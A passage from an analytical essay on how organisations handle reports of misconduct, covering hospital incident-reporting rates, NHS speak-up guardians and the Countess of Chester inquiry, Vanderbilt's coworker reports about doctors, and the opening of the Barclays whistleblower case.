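| Unreported events | 860 | 372 |

Hospital B has 40% less harm but 63% more reports, so ranking the two hospitals by number of reports would make it look more dangerous. Ten of the 34 administrators HHS OIG interviewed said data from their systems were sometimes difficult to interpret.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, found a similar pattern in a 1996 study of eight hospital units. Units whose staff rated their nurse managers' leadership more highly had more detected drug errors. She suggested that good leaders made people more willing to admit and discuss mistakes, so more were detected. Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in patients. But if she was right, the person in charge of a unit influences how many reports its staff make, including any about that person.

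### Who files reports, and about whom

Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 study, and various other staff filed the rest. Nurses may have filed the most because hospitals employ many of them and they spend much of their time with patients, rather than because they are more willing to report than doctors. In a hospital with four nurses for every doctor, nurses would file 80% of the two groups' reports if both reported at the same rate per person.

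Interviews also suggest that nurses do report more than physicians in some departments. *Incident reporting systems* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016) used 85 interviews to compare general internal medicine with obstetrics and neonatology. In general internal medicine, nurses reported far more than physicians, and staff saw reporting as punitive. The evidence on rank is less clear. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (2025) found that studies disagreed about whether junior or senior staff reported more.

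If doctors report little, hospitals lose reports from some of the people best able to recognise a senior doctor's poor judgment. A nurse may see that an operation went badly, while another surgeon can tell whether it should have gone ahead. But that surgeon may depend on the one who operated for referrals or a promotion.

The federal studies cannot show how often staff criticise a senior clinician in their reports. HHS OIG started with harmed patients and checked whether hospitals had recorded the harm, without counting whose conduct the reports described. A hospital could have many reports but few about senior clinicians. Suppose senior clinicians' misconduct contributed to 50 of the 1,000 events at Hospital A. At a capture rate of 14%, staff would report seven of them. If fear halved the rate for these events, staff would report only three or four, but the hospital would still have about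 137 reports in all. Some of those three or four might describe the patient's injury without mentioning the clinician.

### Weapons, downgrades and targets

Someone can also file an incident report to harm a colleague. *Sick Children Crying for Help* discusses reports about the care of children, which often listed "failure to follow protocol" as a contributing cause. It raises the possibility that some were closer to a supervisor "writing up" an employee for the personnel file than to a warning about patient safety. The commentary questions the reports' wording but does not measure how many had such a motive.

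Such reports would mostly harm junior staff, because supervisors would use the system against their subordinates. They would do more harm in a hospital that fed incident reports into a disciplinary scheme like Norton's. There, a report could push a disliked colleague towards dismissal, and a nurse who reported her own mistake would supply evidence against herself.

Managers can also game the system when they grade, investigate and close reports. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, a 2025 survey, healthcare staff complained that handlers underestimated reports and that the outcome depended on who handled them. Deliberate downgrading of serious events by managers could explain these complaints, but so could overwork or honest disagreement about severity.

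The reasons hospitals gave HHS OIG for not investigating are similarly ambiguous. In the 2012 study, they left 12 of the 40 reported events uninvestigated because they thought each was an isolated incident. In the later study, they said some events were known complications or that they had already dealt with the cause. These decisions may have been sensible, but a manager who wanted to protect a senior surgeon could give the same reasons. Independent reviewers could test for this by regrading a random sample of closed reports and checking whether the manager's grades were lower than theirs when a senior person was involved.

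Hospitals are also selective about what they tell outsiders. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* compared captured events with the reporting rules of states and of CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 captured events but reported only five. They voluntarily reported another seven to outside groups for learning purposes, so secrecy probably doesn't fully explain the missing reports.

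Regulators that judge hospitals by their incident reports can encourage them to manipulate the counts. English regulators have used national incident data to assess hospital safety (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*). Managers have a reason to discourage reports if a regulator treats a high count as a sign of danger, and to collect trivial ones if it treats a high count as a sign of openness. Hospital A could overtake Hospital B by asking staff for 90 more reports about minor near misses, while its capture rate for real harm stayed at 14%. This argument rests on incentives and does not show that hospitals have manipulated their counts in this way.

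US hospital accreditors told HHS OIG in the 2012 study that they looked mainly at how hospitals used information about harmful events, and seldom at how hospitals collected it. A hospital could therefore pass an inspection even if its staff reported little of the harm. In 2025, HHS OIG recommended that CMS have inspectors prioritize the Medicare rule on tracking and preventing harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG's page lists the recommendation as closed in November 2025 without being implemented.

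### The case for systems that only learn

Defenders of incident reporting can reply that a system for learning does not need to capture every incident. A hospital can find out why patients fall without a report on every fall. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, whose authors had analysed more than 60,000 reports, argues that a structured reading of staff's own descriptions can reveal causes and ways to prevent a recurrence. Administrators in the 2012 study also valued staff reports for giving more detail about the circumstances than other methods did.

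Only 5 of the 40 reports led to a change in policy or practice. On this view, that is no great failure, because a single event rarely reveals a hospital-wide fault. Three of the five changes came from reviews of several events together.

Research only partly supports this defence. *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed the published studies and found that the systems had helped to improve processes of care. But it found little evidence that incident reporting was better than other methods at identifying hazards. *The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) argued that healthcare had concentrated on building databases and forms and neglected investigation. Macrae wrote that "we collect too much and do too little". The 2025 survey of healthcare staff cites an earlier study in which only 3% of processed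 reports included written recommendations on preventing a recurrence.

Keeping reports separate from discipline still helps, because people are more likely to admit their own mistakes if they won't lose their jobs for it. It works less well when a powerful person causes the harm and will not change. If a surgeon keeps skipping a safety check, reviewers who look only for faulty procedures may rewrite the checklist and retrain the nurses. If they review each injury separately, they may never notice that the same surgeon was present every time. Some hospitals have added other channels for such concerns, including speak-up guardians in England and a system at Vanderbilt University's medical centre that collects coworkers' reports about individual doctors.

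## NHS speak-up guardians and the Countess of Chester Hospital

Staff at hospitals and other healthcare organisations in England can take almost any concern about their work to a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, who helps it reach someone able to act. Incident forms record what happened to a patient, but staff can also tell a guardian about a bullying surgeon or a chief executive who ignores warnings. The role came out of barrister Sir Robert Francis's 2015 review of how the National Health Service (NHS) treated staff who spoke up. He had already led an inquiry into failures of care at the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust. NHS trusts are public bodies that run hospitals and have their own boards.

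### Who guardians work for

Every organisation that provides services under the NHS standard contract in England should have a guardian, according to *Freedom to Speak Up Annual Report 2025* (May, 2025). More than 1,300 people held the role by 2025 (National Guardian's Office, *Annual Report 2025*, 2025). The National Guardian's Office supported guardians and published figures on their cases. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, appointed the National Guardian, who led the office.

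Most reports to guardians are confidential rather than anonymous. The guardian and the person speaking up agree on what to pass on, and the guardian takes the matter to a manager or director who can look into it. Like an ombuds office, guardians do not normally investigate cases themselves. Some of the benefit comes from the conversation itself, and May writes that staff often feel "lighter" after talking through what troubles them.

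Guardians work for the organisation whose staff they help, which limits their independence. Francis proposed that the chief executive should appoint the guardian, who would act independently. He also wanted a non-executive director, the NHS equivalent of an independent director, to receive concerns directly. A guardian who hears a complaint about an executive can go to that director, to the chair of the board or, outside the organisation, to the CQC.

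All of these routes depend on the guardian being willing to bypass a powerful colleague. Suppose a guardian spends two days a week in the role and three as a ward manager under the director of nursing. If a nurse accuses that director of hiding a safety problem, the guardian has to take a complaint about their own boss to the board. A full-time guardian avoids this conflict but still depends on the trust for a salary and enough hours to do the work. The National Guardian's Office reported in 2025 that trusts were appointing more full-time guardians.

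### More cases and less confidence

The table gives the main national figures from *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (National Guardian's Office, 2026). "Detriment" is the NHS term for retaliation. The last column covers only people who gave feedback.

| Year | Cases | Anonymous | Perceived detriment | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 5.1% | – |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | 12.2% | 4.6% | – |
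| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | 11.7% | 3.1% | 84.6% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 10.4% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 9.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 9.5% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

Guardians now hear more than five times as many cases as in 2017/18, although the total fell by 1% in the latest year. Trusts accounted for about 82% of the increase since 2019/20, and some of the growth came from other organisations, such as other healthcare providers. Few hotlines have uptake figures this good, but the number of reports alone cannot show whether staff became more willing to speak.

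The share of staff who said they would speak up again fell from 85.3% to 75.9% between 2019/20 and 2025/26, while the number of cases more than doubled. One would expect the share to rise if staff had become more confident. Most of the fall came from people who said they did not know, whose share rose from 6.5% to 14.3%, while the share answering "no" rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%. Feedback was equivalent to 27.5% of cases in both years, so a change in the response rate does not explain the fall. People who had given up on the process may not have replied at all.

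The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking Up annual data report published* (2025) similarly found falling confidence that organisations would address concerns. It also said that workers valued their guardians. Both could be true if staff trusted the guardian but doubted the managers who would have to fix the problem. Some may even go to a guardian because they have stopped expecting anything from their manager. In the office's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), a minister wrote that the NHS Staff Survey showed a need for further action on psychological safety, the sense that one can speak without being punished.

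The figures on detriment are more encouraging, since the share of cases involving it has fallen by more than two-fifths. In the decision rule's terms, guardians may have lowered the chance of punishment (r) without raising the chance of success (q). However, the number of cases involving detriment tripled, from 361 to 1,104. Guardians may also never hear from someone whose career stalls a year after their case closes.

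Registered nurses and midwives brought 27.7% of cases in 2025/26, administrative and clerical staff 20.1%, and doctors and dentists 6.9%. About 17.5% of cases involved patient safety or quality of care, down from 32% in 2017/18, although the number of such cases nearly tripled. Far more involved the safety or wellbeing of workers (40.7%) or inappropriate attitudes and behaviour (41.3%), and one case can count in several categories. The categories don't include the rank of the person a case is about, so they don't show how many cases concern chief executives rather than, for example, ward managers, and there could be almost none.

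### Closing the national office

In 2025, after Penny Dash reviewed the bodies responsible for patient safety, the government accepted that the National Guardian's Office should close, though guardians will remain. According to the office's *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026), its responsibilities are moving to healthcare providers and its functions are being combined with other work on staff voice at NHS England, with oversight by the CQC. The office was still preparing to close in May 2026.

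One argument for the change is that a trust's board can remove an executive, which the national office could not do. But the change gives more responsibility for guardians to the organisations whose executives they may have to challenge. A guardian under pressure from a chief executive will have one fewer specialist body to turn to. Whoever takes over the national figures could make them more useful by recording how many cases concern a director and who decided them.

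### The deaths at the Countess of Chester

The Countess of Chester Hospital, in north-west England, had about 600 beds and 4,400 staff. In June 2015, three babies died within two weeks on its neonatal unit, which cares for sick and premature newborns. More died over the following year, and some of the unit's consultants (senior doctors) came to suspect a nurse, Lucy Letby. Juries later convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others (Lowden, 2026, *Thirlwall Inquiry*).

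Letby's convictions are in dispute. The courts rejected her appeals, but a group of international experts has since challenged the medical evidence against her. According to Private Eye, lawyers for bereaved parents replied that the experts' summary reports contained serious errors. In September 2026 the Criminal Cases Review Commission was still considering whether to send her case back to the Court of Appeal. Lady Justice Thirlwall's public inquiry, which published its report that month, did not examine whether the convictions were right.

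In 2016 the hospital's executives knew that there had been a run of deaths and that senior doctors suspected Letby, but they had no proof of her guilt. One need not decide whether the suspicion was correct to ask whether they handled it properly. Delay endangered babies if the suspicion was correct, and if it was wrong, delay left an innocent nurse under suspicion and the real causes of the deaths unsettled.

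Concerns about risk at the hospital went to a group of its own executives, who would also decide whether to call the police. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript Opening Statements* (2024) describes this Corporate Directors Group as the most senior risk management committee for most of the period. Its members included the chief executive, Tony Chambers, who chaired it; the medical director, Ian Harvey; the director of nursing, Alison Kelly; and Stephen Cross, who was responsible for legal affairs.

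### When the executives knew

The consultants made no clear accusation at first. On 2 July 2015 a panel that included Kelly and Stephen Brearey, the unit's lead consultant, discussed the three June deaths. Brearey later recalled someone mentioning that Letby had been present at all three, but said he was not very concerned at that stage. In October he attributed another baby's death to a probable bowel condition. A review in February 2016, with a specialist from another hospital, also looked for clinical causes.

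On 17 March 2016 the unit's manager, Eirian Powell, emailed Kelly to ask for a meeting. Powell wrote that there had been eight deaths instead of the usual two or three a year, and that one nurse had been on duty before or during them. She added that a doctor had also been a common factor, though less often, and that the review had found "nothing obvious". Almost a month later she emailed again to ask what Kelly thought.

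In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Written Closing Submission of Senior Management Team* (2025), Chambers, Harvey, Kelly and the personnel director, Susan Hodkinson, said nobody had told them of a suspicion of deliberate harm until after a death on 24 June 2016. They read Powell's email as a sign of some undiscovered problem with care. They also pointed out that another consultant, Ravi Jayaram, said he had seen Letby attack a baby in February 2016 but did not tell senior managers until March 2017.

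The four argued that fear of the executives could not explain the consultants' silence, because relations had been good until mid-2016. A CQC report in February 2016 rated the hospital "good" and praised its executives for responding to issues that staff raised. The argument is reasonable, but people can hesitate to accuse a colleague of murder even when their bosses are approachable. Brearey described his suspicion as a "growing nagging concern" with no single decisive moment.

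Thirlwall's conclusions were less favourable to the executives. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026), the health secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that, according to the inquiry, clinicians had raised the possibility of deliberate harm early on. The emails make the executives' interpretation understandable, but they do not explain why the executives asked so few questions. With eight deaths and one nurse's name recurring, they had enough reason to ask Powell directly whether she suspected that nurse. A vague report is a reason to ask more, and Powell's answer would also have made clear what the executives knew.

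### Eleven months of internal reviews

After the June 2016 deaths, the consultants told executives outright that they suspected Letby. In July the executives moved her to the hospital's Risk and Patient Safety Team, and she never worked with patients there again. But the police did not begin investigating until May 2017, almost 11 months after the deaths.

Meanwhile, the hospital sought outside opinions, including a service review by the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health. A service review is a poor way to test an accusation of murder because it examines how a department runs rather than what one person did. Harvey told the inquiry he understood the consultants' anger that the report did not reflect what they remembered telling the college. Thirlwall concluded that the college should have recognised as soon as it was engaged that this was a matter for the police.

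The executives said they waited because they had no direct evidence against Letby, only what they called a "gut feeling", and wanted to rule out other explanations before going to the police. Cross also advised that a police investigation would have serious consequences for the hospital and the families. Parents who had already grieved might learn of a criminal investigation into deaths that turned out to be natural. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the inquiry that the hospital's death rate in 2015 was high but not an outlier, with nine deaths, by his count, against eight at a comparable hospital in Blackpool.

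They also cited Rebecca Leighton, a nurse at another English hospital, who spent six weeks in prison after police wrongly accused her of poisoning patients in 2011. Her case shows how much harm a false suspicion can do, but it supports investigating carefully more than it supports leaving the investigation to the hospital. Police can obtain evidence that a medical review cannot, and the executives could have asked them for advice without naming a suspect. The executives now accept that they could have done this and say they should have involved the police earlier, but they deny that Chambers tried to obstruct a referral.

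### The grievance and the apology

In September 2016 the hospital began considering a formal grievance from Letby about how colleagues had treated her and how the trust had removed her from the unit. An independent chair upheld it and recommended that the consultants write her a letter of apology and attend mediation. The consultants wrote the letter early in 2017. By then Letby was exploring a return to clinical work, so her removal from the unit might not have lasted.

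The grievance process was designed to settle employment disputes, and the executives said it had no bearing on clinical questions. But it made the consultants who had reported Letby the subjects of a complaint before anyone had established whether they were right. Other doctors in the hospital would have seen consultants report a suspected killer and then apologise to her. Letby was entitled to a fair hearing whether or not she was guilty, so abolishing grievances in such cases would be wrong. The hospital could have protected her position and postponed the hearing until an outside investigation ended.

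The executives conceded that they should have paused the process, and that it had affected "the ability and willingness of staff to raise concerns". They said their whistleblowing procedures were still in their infancy. They denied intending to report the consultants to the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, and said they had tried to protect them from a referral by Letby or her family. Two other consultants, Elizabeth Newby and Murthy Saladi, also described a breakdown of trust with management, according to Starkie, in *Thirlwall Inquiry*.

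Doubts about the convictions have changed how some people see the grievance. Hammond points out in *The Lessons of the Lucy Letby Case* that the jury never saw the full grievance report, which the inquiry released almost ten years after it was written. If Letby is innocent, her complaint of unfair treatment looks much stronger. It would still have been a mistake to demand an apology while the cause of the deaths was unresolved.

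### The inquiry's findings and the board's part

Thirlwall found "a complete failure" to protect babies on the unit, although doctors had repeatedly raised concerns (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026, *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*). She concluded that earlier action would have saved some babies. That conclusion depends on Letby's convictions being right, unlike her criticism of how the hospital handled its doctors' warnings.

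She also referred to an exercise in "spin" to steer the matter away from the police. *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Ham, 2026) reports that the inquiry criticised Chambers, Harvey and Kelly for obstructing a police investigation and acting to protect the hospital's reputation. Police are investigating possible corporate manslaughter at the hospital and possible gross negligence manslaughter by three former senior managers.

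The consultants were first concerned about a nurse. Their concern came to be about leaders when they came to believe that the executives were refusing to deal with it, and they then needed to report to someone who did not answer to Chambers. The board was the obvious choice. It held an extraordinary meeting in July 2016 and discussed the deaths several times, but accepted the executives' plan.

One non-executive director worried about letting Letby work under supervision and raised this with Kelly directly, keeping the chair informed. The other directors supported the chair's view that the executives were doing enough. Chris Ham, a health policy expert who has served on several NHS boards, thinks the inquiry was too easy on this board. He notes that non-executives typically work only three or four days a month and rely on executives for information. Many also lack clinical expertise. The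 Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37* records that the hospital's non-executives included accountants and people from business.

Neither OpenAI's board nor the Countess's had findings from someone it had chosen itself. OpenAI's directors acted on a report about their chief executive without an independent inquiry. The Countess's directors had several inquiries, but executives whose judgment was in question had arranged them. If the hospital's chair had met the consultants without the executives and hired an investigator, or had called the police, the directors would not have had to choose between two groups of senior staff based on the executives' evidence.

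A speak-up guardian might have helped the consultants arrange such a meeting, but the guardian system was still new. Anonymity would have been little use to the consultants, because the executives already knew who they were. A guardian secure enough to oppose the chief executive who employed them could also have objected to the apology. John Gibbs, another of the consultants, told the inquiry that he regretted not bypassing hospital management in 2015, according to Switalskis' *Thirlwall Inquiry*.

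### A duty to act on suspicion

The main remedy the Thirlwall Inquiry recommends, in *Chapter 45*, is a one-page protocol for suspicions that a healthcare professional has deliberately harmed a patient. Managers would have to act immediately on any suspicion raised in good faith, even if they did not believe it and the person raising it was unsure. They could decline to act only if the suspicion was obviously irrational or malicious, and would have to record why. The first step would probably be to move the suspect away from patients.

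Acting this early means moving many innocent people. As an invented example, suppose one in 20 such suspicions is correct, and a guilty person who stayed at work would kill one more patient before an inquiry finished. Moving the suspect in all 20 cases would save one life and take 19 innocent people off their wards for a few months. A manager who waited until guilt seemed more likely than not would move nobody, because each suspicion is 95% likely to be wrong. The rule is therefore easier to defend if a move is temporary, carries full pay and does not imply guilt.

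The same rule would make malicious accusations more tempting. Someone who wanted to remove a rival could report a vague suspicion, and a manager might find it hard to show that the report was obviously malicious. Recording each decision would help, because a later reviewer could notice that one person had made several baseless accusations.

Thirlwall also made recommendations about boards, so Ham's criticism is somewhat too strong. Non-executive directors would receive training on suspicions about staff, and every trust would need a way for its board to monitor all deaths of children and babies. The person responsible for a neonatal unit's data would report to the medical director and the board immediately if the figures required urgent action. With these measures in place, directors at the Countess could have learned about the rise in deaths without waiting for an executive to tell them.

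## Vanderbilt's coworker reports about doctors

Thirlwall's protocol would make hospital managers act on a single suspicion of deliberate harm. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, has a system for less serious complaints about doctors, such as shouting at a nurse or skipping a safety check. One report leads only to a private conversation, but the consequences grow if reports about the same doctor accumulate. Many reports come from people with less power than the doctor. Nurses filed 70% of a random sample of 120 reports, according to *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks*.

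### From a report to a conversation

*Using Coworker Observations to Promote Accountability for Disrespectful and Unsafe Behaviors* (Webb, Dmochowski and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Co-Worker Observation Reporting System works. In one example, a surgeon refuses to change his gown and gloves partway through an operation, although the hospital's infection-prevention plan requires it. A nurse reports this online, and a risk manager reads the report within two hours. If it alleged something unlawful or egregious, the risk manager would send it to official investigators. Otherwise it goes to Vanderbilt's Center for Patient and Professional Advocacy, where staff classify it and look for earlier reports about the same surgeon.

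A trained "messenger", usually another doctor in the department, receives the report within one working day and should share it with the doctor it concerns within five. The messenger meets that doctor privately, describes what a coworker perceived, accepts that there may be another side to the story, and asks the doctor to reflect. Nobody investigates whether the coworker's account is accurate. Trainers teach messengers that investigating would add little, because witnesses often disagree and a real problem will lead to more reports.

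A second report leads to another conversation. After a third within three years, the department chair or a delegate gives the surgeon a folder with the text of the reports and a graph comparing his total with his colleagues'. The chair avoids arguing about any one report and asks him to consider why he has more reports than his colleagues. If reports continue, he may have to follow a written plan, which can include a medical and behavioural health evaluation. The last step is disciplinary action. Department chairs and a senior associate dean decide whether to take any step after the folder.

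### A few doctors with many reports

Coworkers filed 372 reports from January 2012 to December 2014. Of these, 344 were about doctors and the rest were about other clinicians, such as nurse practitioners. About 85% of Vanderbilt's 1,352 doctors had no reports. Thirty-four doctors (2.5%) had three or more, and they accounted for 42% of the reports about doctors.

If the 344 reports had fallen on doctors at random, only about three doctors would have had three or more. Some doctors therefore attract more reports than others, though their jobs may be part of the reason. *Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers* (Cooper, Hickson and colleagues, 2024) studied 35,120 doctors in the programme, which had spread to 193 hospitals and practices. Between 2018 and 2022, 13.8% of surgeons had at least one report, compared with 5.6% of doctors who neither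 operate nor carry out procedures. Surgeons may behave worse, but they also work under stress in teams whose members depend on one another.

Of the doctors, 1.0% had a pattern of repeated reports. This share is not directly comparable with the 2.5% at Vanderbilt because the programme now identifies patterns with a proprietary formula that gives more weight to recent and severe reports.

### Why several weak reports are stronger than one

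A single unverified report is weak evidence, since a tired nurse may misread a remark. Several reports are much stronger evidence if the people who filed them acted independently. In a hypothetical hospital, 5% of doctors regularly mistreat colleagues, and each report is three times as likely to be filed about one of them as about any other doctor. The odds that a particular doctor is one of the 5% start at 5 to 95, and each independent report triples them.

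| Independent reports | Chance that the doctor regularly mistreats colleagues |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 81% |

Even after three reports, about two in five of these doctors would be ordinary colleagues who had been unlucky. That is a good reason to start with feedback and leave punishment until later.

The inference fails if reporters coordinate. If one nurse persuades two friends to complain about things they never saw, the second and third reports add nothing and the chance stays at 14%, but a chair who believes the reports are independent will put it at 59%. Reports can also depend on one another without coordination, since three people may describe the same argument or share a prejudice against the same doctor. Escrows that wait for a second report have the same weakness.

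Vanderbilt's original threshold was based on the number of reports, regardless of how many people made them, so one persistent critic could in principle have reached it alone. Some of its leaders worried about such "super-reporters" before the launch, but the data showed no sign of them. The number of potential reporters also matters, because three reports about a doctor with 200 coworkers mean less than three about a doctor with ten.

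### Whether feedback changes doctors' behaviour

By the end of 2014, Vanderbilt had followed 17 doctors for at least a year after they received the folder. Twelve (71%) had no further reports, two had one, and three had two or more. Webb and colleagues concluded that most doctors correct themselves once they see their reports.

The study had no control group, and regression to the mean could explain much of the result. Vanderbilt gave doctors the folder when their counts were unusually high, and such counts tend to fall by themselves. A simple model, in which each doctor has a steady underlying rate of reports and rates differ between doctors, fits the hospital's figures closely. Under this model, about half of doctors with three or more reports in three years would have none in the following year even if nobody spoke to them. That would be eight or nine of the 17, and luck alone would produce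 12 or more about 7% of the time. The feedback may well have helped, but 17 doctors are too few to show it.

Reporting at Vanderbilt was increasing overall, which makes the result somewhat more impressive. But coworkers may stop reporting a doctor because they fear him or think their last report achieved nothing. Vanderbilt could separate some of these explanations by delaying the folder for a random half of the doctors who reach the threshold, while still acting at once on anything dangerous. Staff surveys would then show whether the doctors treated colleagues better or only received fewer reports.

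St Vincent's Health Australia adapted Vanderbilt's approach into a programme called Ethos, which also trains staff to speak up and lets them send colleagues praise. *Evaluation of a culture change program to reduce unprofessional behaviours* (Westbrook, Urwin and colleagues, 2024) surveyed staff at five hospitals before the programme and again two and a half to three years after it began. The share of respondents who experienced incivility or bullying at least weekly fell from 41.7% to 35.5%.

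This study had no control group either, and the response rate fell from 31% to 17%. The second survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some staff may have worked from home and seen less of their colleagues. Westbrook and colleagues argue that the strain of the pandemic should have made behaviour worse. Doctors' own experience of incivility did not measurably change, but only 75 of them answered the second survey. Among all respondents who knew of Ethos, 30% thought it at least slightly effective, 26% thought it ineffective, and most of the others were unsure.

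The wider evidence is also limited. *Interventional strategies for the management of the disruptive physician*, a systematic review, found only seven studies of ways to change disruptive doctors' behaviour, and most were small, retrospective and largely anecdotal.

### Reports and surgical complications

A complaint about rudeness would matter more if it also predicted harm to patients. *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications* (Cooper, Spain and colleagues, 2019) examined 13,653 patients of 202 surgeons at Vanderbilt and Stanford. Complications followed 10.7% of operations by surgeons with no reports in the previous three years, 12.6% by those with one to three, and 14.1% by those with four or more. A surgeon who humiliates people might cause complications by making the team reluctant to point out problems.

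The surgeons with more reports also tended to have sicker patients and longer operations. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers found that the complication rate was 14.3% higher for surgeons with one to three reports, and 11.9% higher for those with four or more, than for surgeons with none. The link was at the edge of statistical significance (P = 0.05) and did not grow stronger with more reports. Deaths and repeat operations did not differ significantly between the groups. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that their findings did not show causation. Several of them worked at the Vanderbilt centre that runs the reporting system and funded the study. The results justify looking more closely at a surgeon with several reports, but are too weak to treat the reports as a measure of surgical skill.

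### Whether the doctor can guess the author

Vanderbilt removes staff names from the reports in the folder, but a reader can still identify the author from the details. One person reported that a doctor had thrown a document under the operating table and "I had to crawl underneath". Removing the name would not hide who that was. Messengers also share reports within days, so the doctor is likely to remember who was in the room. Waiting a few months and combining several incidents would hide authors better, but the doctor would continue to behave badly in the meantime.

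Junior staff seem to worry about this risk. Trainees at another academic medical centre left their names off 60% of negative reports and 39% of positive ones, according to *Implementation of an Online Reporting System to Identify Unprofessional Behaviors and Mistreatment*.

Some Vanderbilt doctors asked who had reported them, saying they wanted to apologise. Trainers tell chairs to discourage this, because a reporter may find even a sincere apology threatening. The hospital treats retaliation as egregious conduct, so cases skip the conversations and go straight to someone with authority. Webb and colleagues counted only the retaliation that someone reported. They recorded two cases and said the hospital dealt with both immediately.

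### Misuse and unfair process

Some doctors who received folders blamed faulty systems or other people, and some thought three reports in three years were too few to count as a pattern. Webb and colleagues also prepared chairs to hear the complaint that "nurses are ganging up on me". Reviewers looked for signs of this and found no bad-faith reports, but that evidence comes from the people who designed the system. Because reviewers didn't investigate the reports, they could catch clumsy coordination more easily than careful coordination.

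Skipping the investigation is reasonable when the only consequence is a conversation, but harder to defend when the same unverified reports support a written plan or a disciplinary case. A hospital could reduce the unfairness by checking the facts before it uses the reports for either purpose, and by letting the doctor add a reply to each report.

The danger is greatest for whistleblowers. If a doctor accuses the hospital of hiding deaths, a few colleagues loyal to the hospital could report him as disrespectful, and further reports could lead to a health evaluation that makes him look unstable. Webb and colleagues describe no such case, but reviewers could guard against one by checking whether the reports began after the doctor raised his concern and whether the people who filed them worked for those he accused.

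Bias is difficult to detect for similar reasons. Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that women received fewer reports than men in earlier studies. Female doctors may treat coworkers better, or coworkers may judge the same behaviour differently depending on the doctor's gender.

### When the subject is a chair or chief executive

In the Australian survey, the offender was more senior than the victim in most instances of 23 of the 26 kinds of bad behaviour. Yet Vanderbilt's escalation process relies on senior people. Department chairs helped choose the threshold for a pattern, and they deliver folders or delegate the task and share in decisions about further action.

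When a report is about a department chair, the hospital can have a chair from another department act as the messenger and the senior associate dean decide what happens next. A messenger from the chair's own department would be a poor choice. Of the first 70 reports whose delivery Vanderbilt tracked, messengers did not share 11, in some cases because they thought a concern was "too petty" or "too vague". A messenger who depends on the chair for a promotion has a reason to judge a concern that way. Comparing how often reports about chairs and reports about other doctors go undelivered would show whether this happens.

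A chief executive has no senior peer in the hospital. The Vanderbilt Health Center for Patient and Professional Advocacy's *Promoting Professionalism Pyramid* assigns the written plan to the person's "authority figure", such as a department chair or chief medical officer. Only the board has that authority over a chief executive, but in Webb and colleagues' account, the chairs and the senior associate dean make the final decisions. The system also covers only doctors and similar clinicians, so a chief executive who is neither may not be covered. Webb and colleagues call leaders' commitment critical to the programme's success, and a chief executive who felt threatened could withdraw theirs or cut the budget.

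Reports about senior leaders also accumulate slowly. If a surgeon works with 100 people and each has a 3% chance of reporting him in a given year, the third report will arrive after about a year on average. If only ten people work closely with a chief executive and each is equally willing to report, the third report will take about ten years. The board would have to act on fewer reports and investigate each one properly, because there would be too few to form a pattern. It also couldn't compare the chief executive with colleagues, since nobody else in the hospital has the same job.

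An early conversation is appropriate when a chief executive interrupts people or loses his temper, and the chair of the board could have it with him. It would be a mistake if he were hiding information from the directors, because it would warn him, which Sutskever tried to avoid doing with Altman. At Vanderbilt, a risk manager separates egregious allegations from ordinary complaints before anyone tells the doctor. For a report about the chief executive, someone who does not work for him would have to make that decision.

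## Barclays, 2016: a chief executive tries to identify a whistleblower

Barclays, one of Britain's largest banks, had specialists who decided how to treat anonymous reports. In June 2016 they opened a case on a letter that criticised the chief executive, Jes Staley, but he still had the bank's security staff search for its author. Two regulators investigated him: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. Most public information about the search comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), its formal decision to fine Staley.

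### Two anonymous letters

A Barclays director received the first letter on 21 June. Its author used the name "John Q. Public", claimed to represent a long-term institutional shareholder, and addressed the letter to the chairman. The letter listed other directors as recipients, but not Staley. The author made personal allegations about an executive whom Barclays had hired at Staley's instigation, asked how Staley had dealt with them at a previous employer, and questioned how Barclays had recruited the executive. The letter was not about safety, but the chief executive's own staff would have to investigate an accusation against him.

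Three days later, Barclays' New York office received another letter raising similar concerns, from people who said they were employees. Barclays' whistleblowing policy covered only employees at the time, but the whistleblowing team, part of the compliance department, treated both letters as whistleblowing reports. The team did not distinguish between internal and external sources, partly because it is hard to tell whether an anonymous author works for the bank.

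The shareholder letter was not addressed to Staley, but he had a copy by 23 June. That day, two senior colleagues asked him to address the board about it. He told the directors that the personal issues were in the past, that he had not made the decision to hire the executive, and that it was still a good appointment. The directors needed to hear his side eventually, but they heard it before anyone had investigated. Staley also emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank and discussed it with another, hoping they would support the executive if the letter became public.

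### The search for the author

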